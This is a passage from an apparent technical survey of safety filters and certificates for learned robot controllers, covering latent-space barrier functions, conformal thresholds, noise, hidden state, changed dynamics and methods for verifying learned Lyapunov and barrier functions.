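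As with GORMPO, penalizing uncertainty in the reward was not enough to prevent failures. A policy trained offline with such a penalty failed in 63% of runs by itself and in 26% with the UNISafe filter. In a harder version of the task, the filter reduced its failure rate from 95% to 36%.

In the real Jenga task, a Franka arm had to pull a block from a tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 720 runs, including 90 failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell in 8% of the replays when UNISafe controlled the overrides, compared with 82% for the ordinary latent filter.

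This is a large difference on real hardware, but the test used only runs that had failed, so it shows how well the filters prevented known mistakes, not how often they would spoil a good move. The tower's arrangement was also essentially the same as in training.

Seo and colleagues give a statistical assurance only for the detection threshold and do not claim a guarantee for the filter as a whole. V comes from approximate reinforcement learning in an imperfect world model, and they warn that predictions can be wrong even where the ensemble agrees.

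### Adapting to errors the robot can observe

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, constructed a case where the UNISafe filter misses a change in dynamics. They trained a world model on ordinary Dubins car runs and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The images and actions in the zone looked familiar, so all the networks in the UNISafe ensemble made the same outdated prediction, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

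A robot can notice such an error by comparing each prediction with what it observes next. At every step, Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. Their filter then uses recent errors to decide how cautious to be:

1. It sets a radius from the errors observed so far, aiming for 20% of future errors to exceed it.
2. It predicts the next latent state for the proposed action.
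3. It searches for the lowest V within that radius of the prediction.
4. It uses the fallback policy if this lowest V is below the safety threshold.

The radius is a percentile of past errors, and the filter adjusts that percentile as it runs. Each error larger than the radius raises the percentile by four points, and each smaller error lowers it by one. A calibration set of earlier runs determines a maximum radius, which keeps the search out of meaningless latent states.

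Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error will exceed the radius. With the settings of their simulated arm, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most 0.3 + 17/T, with a probability of at least 95%. For a run of 100 steps, the bound therefore allows up to 47 errors to exceed the radius, and these could come at the most dangerous moments.

The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which is doubtful in the situations the method is designed for. The adaptive part needs this assumption only because the radius has a maximum, which errors can exceed at every step if the dynamics change enough.

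In a simulated task where a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the model or delayed the images, UNISafe still failed least often, but it left many runs incomplete because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate in these conditions.

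They also tested four filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying both failed and successful runs. When the images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failed runs as the best of the others.

The filter can react only after an error appears, and Cao and Bansal say it does not formally guarantee safety. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also criticises filters that rely on a world model's nominal predictions, and proposes including possible disturbances when computing V.

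### Carrying a guarantee from the latent space to the real system

A CBF on latent states can give a guarantee for the physical system if the errors of the latent model are small enough. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out how small. Suppose that:

- the controller keeps Ḃ ≥ −αB according to the latent model;
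- B changes by at most L per unit of distance in the latent space;
- the true motion of the latent state differs from the model's prediction by at most η, at every state in the region considered.

The error can reduce Ḃ by at most Lη, so on the real system

Ḃ ≥ −αB − Lη

If B falls to −Lη/α, the right-hand side is zero and B cannot fall further. The set where B ≥ −Lη/α is therefore invariant for the real system. For the system to be safe, no unsafe physical state may map into this enlarged set. The barrier therefore needs a safety margin of Lη/α, which is proportional to the error in the dynamics. With L = 1, α = 0.5 and η = 0.05, the margin is 0.1.

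The premise about η is hard to satisfy because it concerns the largest error in the region. In their cartpole experiment, Lutkus and colleagues trained the model to reduce the average error over the logged data. As with the learned G of Kang and colleagues, a small average error does not rule out a large error at a state the controller visits.

The condition on unsafe states is also easy to overlook. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart balancing a pole on a four-metre track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but discards the cart's position and velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on its angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart, so a latent model can predict it perfectly.

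They ran the system twice with the same initial pole angle. The cart started at rest in the middle of the track in one run, and near one end and already moving in the other. The latent states and actions were identical in both runs, but the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 seconds in one run and 1.8 seconds in the other. No check that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish such runs. This includes the ensemble disagreement in UNISafe and the prediction errors that Cao and Bansal measure.

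Mootz and colleagues therefore add a second margin, the *fibre defect*. It is the largest amount by which true safety can drop between a reference state and another reachable state with the same latent representation. If B never overstates the safety of the reference states, the true safety value stays above

−(Lη/α + fibre defect)

and a designer can compensate by building both margins into the barrier. The defect stays finite if the discarded part of the state settles down by itself. If that part can grow without limit and safety gets steadily worse as it does, no latent barrier can work.

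An experiment with 30 pairs of small encoders, trained on the full state of the cart and pole, tested whether the two margins are informative in practice. One encoder in each pair was also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the median estimated fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03, while the dynamics error was if anything slightly larger.

With the estimated margins, the bound would certify safety on part of the track for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra objective. It would not do so for any of the ordinary encoders, although all but one had kept the cart on the track in every test. Good test results therefore did not show whether a guarantee was possible. The estimates came from samples and required the true physical state, so they can help compare encoders but do not certify any of them.

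### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

An encoder that discards information can also make a filter too cautious. If it gives a safe situation and a dangerous one similar latent states, the filter may have to refuse both to be sure of refusing the dangerous one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this effect from logged transitions with labels for safe and unsafe outcomes.

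They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid accepting unsafe transitions only by refusing every cell that contains one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter must refuse. If a cell holds 40 safe transitions and one unsafe one, all 40 count toward the overlap.

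One study compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated maze, where a ball must avoid the walls and a block that appears in a different place in each run. It used the labels to train a classifier on top of an already trained world model, to help train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached |
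|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best on every measure in the table. The planner without a filter also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%.

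The world model's input images showed the block, but its latent state barely encoded the block. When Mootz and colleagues moved the block so that a safe action became unsafe, the classifier on the finished world model gave both scenes the same label in all 600 pairs. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

Doubling the number of cells in the latent space reduced the overlap to 84–86% for the finished world model and 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is also not a lower limit on the share of safe actions that the trained filters in the table refuse, because those filters can make different decisions within a cell. This is how the filter with the separate encoder could refuse only 16% of safe actions.

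All three filters used a conformal threshold, but Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on unsafe actions, the reverse of what UNISafe does. This calibration is meant to ensure that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%. That is closer to what a safety filter needs, but it requires a representative sample of unsafe actions, which nobody can collect for situations that the data do not cover.

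The 2% target is also an average over all kinds of unsafe action. The classifier on the finished world model met it, accepting 1.8% of unsafe actions overall, but accepted 15% of those that involved the block. The calibration actions were random, so the guarantee does not extend to actions that a planner selects.

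## Noise, hidden state, changed dynamics and the checking of learned guarantees

The guarantees for Lyapunov density models and for logs without dead ends depend on four assumptions: the state and action determine the next state exactly, the controller observes the whole state, the dynamics haven't changed since the log was recorded, and the learned function satisfies its inequality at every point. Real systems often violate these assumptions, and each violation weakens the guarantees in a different way.

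### What staying inside means under noise

If a controller has a 0.1% chance of being outside the well-covered region at each step, regardless of earlier steps, it spends 99.9% of its time inside on average. But its chance of staying inside for a whole run of 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without leaving, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%. A controller can therefore spend nearly all its time inside on average and still be likely to leave during a long run, and even a high probability of staying inside for a whole run is not a guarantee.

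No controller can guarantee that the state stays in a bounded region if the noise is unbounded. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the state must stay between −1 and 1. The controller can set the next state to any value, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added. Even with the best choice, 0, the state has about a 32% chance of leaving the interval at each step, so only about 2% of runs stay inside for ten steps.

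Weaker noise only delays the exit. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the risk of leaving is about 0.006% per step, but 47% of runs leave within 10,000 steps. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues note in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) that a system with unbounded noise will eventually leave any bounded set with probability 1. Whatever the controller does, the chance of leaving the set at each step is at least some fixed p > 0, so the chance of staying inside for K steps is at most (1 − p)^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows. No LDM can therefore guarantee that such a system stays in D_c if D_c is bounded.

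### Robust invariant sets

Guarantees can again hold with certainty if the noise is bounded. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, call a set *robust control invariant* if some control law keeps every state that starts in the set inside it at all later times, under every permitted disturbance. When the controller acts, it has access to the current state but not the coming disturbance.

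The one-dimensional system s′ = 1.1s + a shows what this costs. With pushes of at most 0.5, the agent can stay between −5 and 5. Now add a disturbance of up to w at each step. At the edge r of a robust invariant range, the strongest inward push must overcome both the drift and the worst disturbance:

1.1r − 0.5 + w ≤ r, so r ≤ 5 − 10w

With w = 0.3, the agent can guarantee only that it stays between −2 and 2. Above w = 5/11, or about 0.45, no robust invariant set exists, because the range in which the pushes can hold the state is narrower than the spread of the noise. Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for disturbance sizes at which no such set can exist in linear systems with many dimensions. In unstable systems, the critical size depends largely on how fast the state diverges without control.

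An LDM is robust in the same sense if condition 1 holds for every next state that the noise can produce. The proof of Theorem 5.3 then works as before. But the usual training does not produce such a function, because each logged transition records only one outcome of the noise, not necessarily the worst, and fitting G by least squares moves it towards the average of the targets.

*Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (Kiani and Lagoa, 2025) instead uses the noise limit to work out every model that could have produced the data, then looks for a set that is invariant under all of them. This accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics as well as future noise, but it depends on the assumed noise limit being correct.

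### Supermartingale certificates

A condition on averages can still give a probability for the whole run. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value. *Ville's inequality* states that if such a quantity W is never negative, then

P(W ever reaches λ) ≤ E[W₀] / λ

Suppose an undiscounted G is never negative and meets condition 1 on average over the noise. If the controller always takes the action with the lowest G, G is a supermartingale along the run. The chance that it ever reaches λ is at most G₀/λ, where G₀ is its starting value. Since G is at least as large as the energy, the same bound applies to the chance that the density ever falls to e^(−λ).

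In the earlier example, a pair with G = 1 led to a value of 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Ville's inequality limits the chance of reaching 10 to 1/10, which matches the actual probability. An averaged condition like that of Han and colleagues can therefore support a probabilistic guarantee, but not the certainty they infer from it. Their discount factor γ weakens this guarantee because it multiplies the limit by 1/γ^T over T steps. With γ = 0.99, the 10% limit becomes 27% after 100 steps.

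The limit is also weak in terms of density. An agent that starts with G = log 8 has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a density of 8⁻¹⁰, about one billionth. For a chance of at most 1%, the density level drops to 8⁻¹⁰⁰.

Persistent noise causes a further difficulty. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) cites a result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. A common response is to settle for a finite run and let the certificate worsen slightly at each step. Let B be a barrier function that never exceeds B_max and falls by at most δ per step in expectation. Theorem 1 of *Bounding Stochastic Safety* then gives

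P(B < 0 at some point within K steps) ≤ 1 − (B(s₀) − δK) / B_max

The proof applies Ville's inequality to W_k = B_max − B(s_k) + δ(K − k):

1. W_k is never negative up to step K, because B never exceeds B_max.
2. The last term falls by δ at each step, which cancels the largest expected rise in −B, so W_k is a supermartingale.
3. If B falls below zero, W_k exceeds B_max. The chance of this is at most W₀/B_max, which equals the right-hand side above.

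With B_max = 10, B(s₀) = 9 and δ = 0.001, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 20%. After 9,000 steps the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer provides a guarantee.

Cosner and colleagues obtain a tighter limit from Freedman's inequality, which also uses the size and variance of individual shocks. In the same example, suppose B never falls more than 1 below its expected next value and its standard deviation per step is at most 0.05. The limit over 1,000 steps drops from 20% to less than 0.1%. Most of the gain comes from knowing the noise well, and a user with only a log would have to estimate it.

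Specialists have also wrongly inferred certainty from averages. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) adapted the barrier condition to continuous random noise and stated that a controller meeting it would keep the system safe with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that both the theorem and its proof are invalid.

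For example, in one dimension, if B = s and the controller sets the velocity to −s, the condition holds, but the state drifts towards the boundary at 0 and random noise eventually carries it across. A modified condition from So and colleagues does ensure safety with probability 1, and they also discuss the role of unbounded controls in such results.

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) consider the set of states from which a given policy stays in a region forever with probability 1. From any state in this set, the probability of staying forever, averaged over the possible next states, must still be 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, the next state is almost surely in the set too, so the set is invariant under the policy up to events of probability zero.

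### When two states look the same

In Appendix E of their paper, Kang and colleagues extend the LDM to a controller that receives an observation o instead of the full state s. They apply the same method to an averaged system, f_obs(o,a), which gives the expected next observation over all the states that could have produced o.

The average next observation may be one that never occurs next. For example, suppose a cart shuttles between −1 and 1, and a camera shows its position but not its direction. The cart coasts at 0, and any of ten different pushes turns it around at either end. Half of the log is therefore coasting at 0, and each of the 20 combinations of an end and a push makes up 1/40 of the log.

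From 0, the cart moves to −1 or 1 with equal probability, so it stays at 0 in the averaged system. The maximal LDM of that system gives coasting a value of log 2 and guarantees a density of 1/2 forever, but the next pair actually has a density of 1/40.

Proposition E.1 has the same form as the fitting-error bound for fully observed systems:

average |Ĝ_K − Ĝ*| ≤ Rε_obs / (1 − γ) + γ^K · max |E − Ĝ*|

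Here Ĝ* belongs to the averaged system, and ε_obs adds a second term to the ordinary fitting error. This term is the average difference between the backup at the expected next observation and the backup averaged over the observations that actually followed.

For the cart, without a discount, the first backup gives coasting a value of log 2 and the second gives log 40. These values differ by about 3.0 on half of the data, so the extra term is about 1.5. With R = 20 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the average error is about 3,000, although no energy in the logged data exceeds 3.7.

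The bound also measures distance from the wrong value. In the cart example, training on the logged transitions gives log 40, which is the correct warning, but the proposition counts this as an error because the averaged system's value is log 2. Getting the correct warning is partly luck, since averaging over outcomes can also hide a rare bad one.

ε_obs does not always shrink as the log grows. A log of any size contains the same two outcomes after 0, and the difference between the backups stays at 3.0. Kang and colleagues' statement that ε_obs shrinks in proportion to 1/√|D| for smooth functions therefore cannot be true in general.

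Adding earlier observations can help, as noted in the appendix. If the cart was at −1 a moment ago, it is moving right, so two successive positions determine the next one and the extra term disappears. History does not help with a hidden quantity that has not yet affected the observations, such as a patch of ice ahead.

Another approach is to estimate the hidden state and add a margin for the estimation error. If the estimate is within e of the true state and B changes by at most L per unit of distance, then keeping B above L × e at the estimated state keeps it above zero at the true state. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound such errors. The paper assumes known dynamics, a known relation between states and measurements, and bounded measurement noise, which is much more than a log provides.

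### When the dynamics change after logging

A set can stop being invariant without any change in the data. In the one-dimensional system with pushes of at most 0.5, suppose the recorded states evenly cover −10 to 10 and the recorded pushes are equally spread out in every state. An agent that starts at 4 and pushes inwards as hard as it can stays within the invariant range, −5 to 5. The table shows three changes that each halve this range.

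| Change | New rule for the next state | Range in which the agent can stay | Step at which it leaves the old range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1s + a | −5 to 5 | never |
| Less friction, so the state drifts faster | 1.2s + a | −2.5 to 2.5 | 3 |
| A heavier load, which halves the effect of a push | 1.1s + a/2 | −2.5 to 2.5 | 6 |
| An opponent who pushes back by up to 0.25 | 1.1s + a + w | −2.5 to 2.5 | 6 |

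The density model and G depend only on the old log, so neither changes when friction falls. The agent's density stays the same until the ninth step, when the agent passes 10. G gives an earlier warning because it jumps to infinity at 5, which the agent passes on the third step. Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals the change after the first push. The old model predicts that this push will take the agent from 4 to 3.9, but the agent arrives at 4.3.

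In a noisy system, a single unexpected step may be due to chance, so *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence over a run. In its example, a robot moves 0.01 towards a target at each step, or slips back as far with probability 1/4. Its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that it will eventually arrive. The robot may slip more often on a slope, and the proof then fails.

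Their monitor places imaginary bets that the condition is false:

1. It starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step.
2. A slip multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.75λ, and a forward step multiplies it by 1 − 0.25λ.
3. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20 however long the monitor runs. If the robot slips half the time, a monitor with a constant stake of 0.5 typically needs about 32 steps to raise an alarm.

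Subtle changes take much longer to detect. In a simulated building with a 12% heating loss, a monitor that gave more weight to evidence from nearby states detected the violation in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. A monitor that weighted all past evidence equally detected it in none of them. When the researchers weakened another controller by 5%, every monitor missed more than half of the violations. A system may have left its safe region long before the alarm, so monitoring can supplement a robust margin but cannot replace it.

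### Checking an inequality between the samples

A learned certificate may violate its own conditions at points not visited during training, even if nothing else goes wrong. Zhang and Fan (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize High-dimensional Unknown Systems Using Lyapunov-guided Exploration*, trained a Lyapunov function and a controller for systems as large as an F-16 simulator with 16 state variables and four inputs. Their method halved the distance to the goal compared with earlier methods while using 5% to 32% as many samples. But the training loss penalises failures of the decrease condition only at recorded states, so a low loss does not rule out failures between them.

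A limit on how fast the condition can change would extend the check to the points between samples. Suppose a sample satisfies the inequality with a margin of 0.1, and the difference between the two sides changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The inequality then holds everywhere within 0.01 of the sample. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this kind of argument to certify a neighbourhood around each sampled point.

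Covering a square with sides of length 1 this way takes about 5,000 samples on a regular grid. Covering a cube of the same side length in the hopper's 15 state and action dimensions takes more than 10³⁴, whereas the hopper's log has about 10⁷ transitions.

### Solvers that check every point

*Branch and bound* computes an upper bound on the worst violation anywhere in a box. If the bound rules out a violation, the algorithm certifies the whole box. Otherwise, unless it has found an actual violation, it splits the box and repeats the check on the smaller boxes, so it does finer checks only where they are needed.

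Better limits allow larger boxes. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use networks whose second and third derivatives they can bound. If the slope at the sample in the example above is only 0.5 and the second derivative is at most 20, the certified radius grows from 0.01 to about 0.078. In six dimensions, this reduces the number of boxes by a factor of roughly 200,000.

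Wei and colleagues also allow disturbances up to a known limit, which may depend on the state. Their Lyapunov function must decrease under the worst disturbance everywhere outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Inside the ball, the disturbance may keep the function from decreasing, so the state settles near the equilibrium rather than exactly at it. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum, a cartpole and a two-dimensional quadrotor, which is usually modeled with six state variables.

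Networks built from *ReLU* units, which output either zero or their input, permit a different kind of exact check. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear in each one. The Hyperlyve program, which Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) present in *Hyperlyve*, lists these regions and checks each separately:

- To check that the function is positive, it tests only the corners of the region, because a linear function on a bounded flat-sided region is lowest at a corner.
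- To check that the function falls along trajectories, it uses branch and bound on the dynamics. The function's slope is constant in the region, which makes the problem much easier than checking the whole space at once.

In a two-dimensional example, a network with eight units produced 16 regions, and Hyperlyve found violations in ten of them. It sends such counterexamples to the training program, which adds them to its data and retrains the network until none remain. Hyperlyve lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

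Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the verification problem is *co-NP-complete*, a difficulty that faster verification does not remove. A proposed counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known algorithm can efficiently show in every case that none exists. Hyperlyve also needs an exact, continuously differentiable formula for the dynamics, which would be hard to provide for a hopper because its contact with the ground is abrupt.

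Noise makes verification even harder. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the solver dReal to check Lyapunov conditions for stochastic systems, and reports that high-dimensional systems remain a significant challenge.

### Statistical checks

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee, but one that does not depend on the dimension of the state space. If 3,000 independently drawn states show no violation, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of states violate the condition. That bound applies only to the distribution the test states were drawn from, and a planner may visit violating states far more often. Even if it visits them only 0.1% of the time, most runs of 1,000 steps could include a violation.

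Testing whole runs of the finished controller is more useful. If 3,000 independent runs all stay inside, then with 95% confidence at least 99.9% of future runs under the same conditions will too. Conformal prediction, applied to the largest error in each run, gives a similar result. But both methods need runs of the new controller, which a user with only logged data cannot collect.

*LUCID* (2025) learns barrier certificates for stochastic systems under a given policy, using data without a formula for the dynamics. It currently requires measurements of the full state. Its certificates depend on dynamics estimated from the sample, and protecting them against behaviour outside that sample requires a stricter barrier condition.

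| Check | What it needs | What it proves | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error on logged samples | The log | Nothing about the points between samples | Little with dimension |
| Samples with a limit on the rate of change | A valid limit and a dense cover | The inequality throughout the covered region | Exponentially with dimension |
| Solver or branch and bound | Formulas for the dynamics and the network | The inequality throughout the region, for those formulas | Steeply; co-NP-complete for the networks of Yarbrough and colleagues |
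| Random test states | Independent draws and a way to test each one | A limit on the share of violations among such states | With the required accuracy, not with dimension |
| Random or conformal test runs | Runs of the finished controller under unchanged conditions | A probability for a new run | With the required accuracy, not with dimension |

In offline learning, the formula available to a solver is usually a learned model, so the solver's proof concerns that model. As with barriers on latent states, a margin of Lη carries it over to the real system, where η is the largest error in the predicted next state and L limits how fast G changes. It is enough to verify that every permitted pair leads to a predicted next state where some action has

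G ≤ −log c − Lη

The log does not contain this worst-case error. How much error the set can tolerate depends on how the data were collected. In the earlier example, familiar actions from a stabilising controller bring the agent from 10 to 5.1 or closer, so the prediction could be wrong by 4.9 without taking it out of the range. With random logged actions, the strongest familiar push is just enough to hold the agent at the edge of the largest invariant set, so any outward error there breaks the guarantee.
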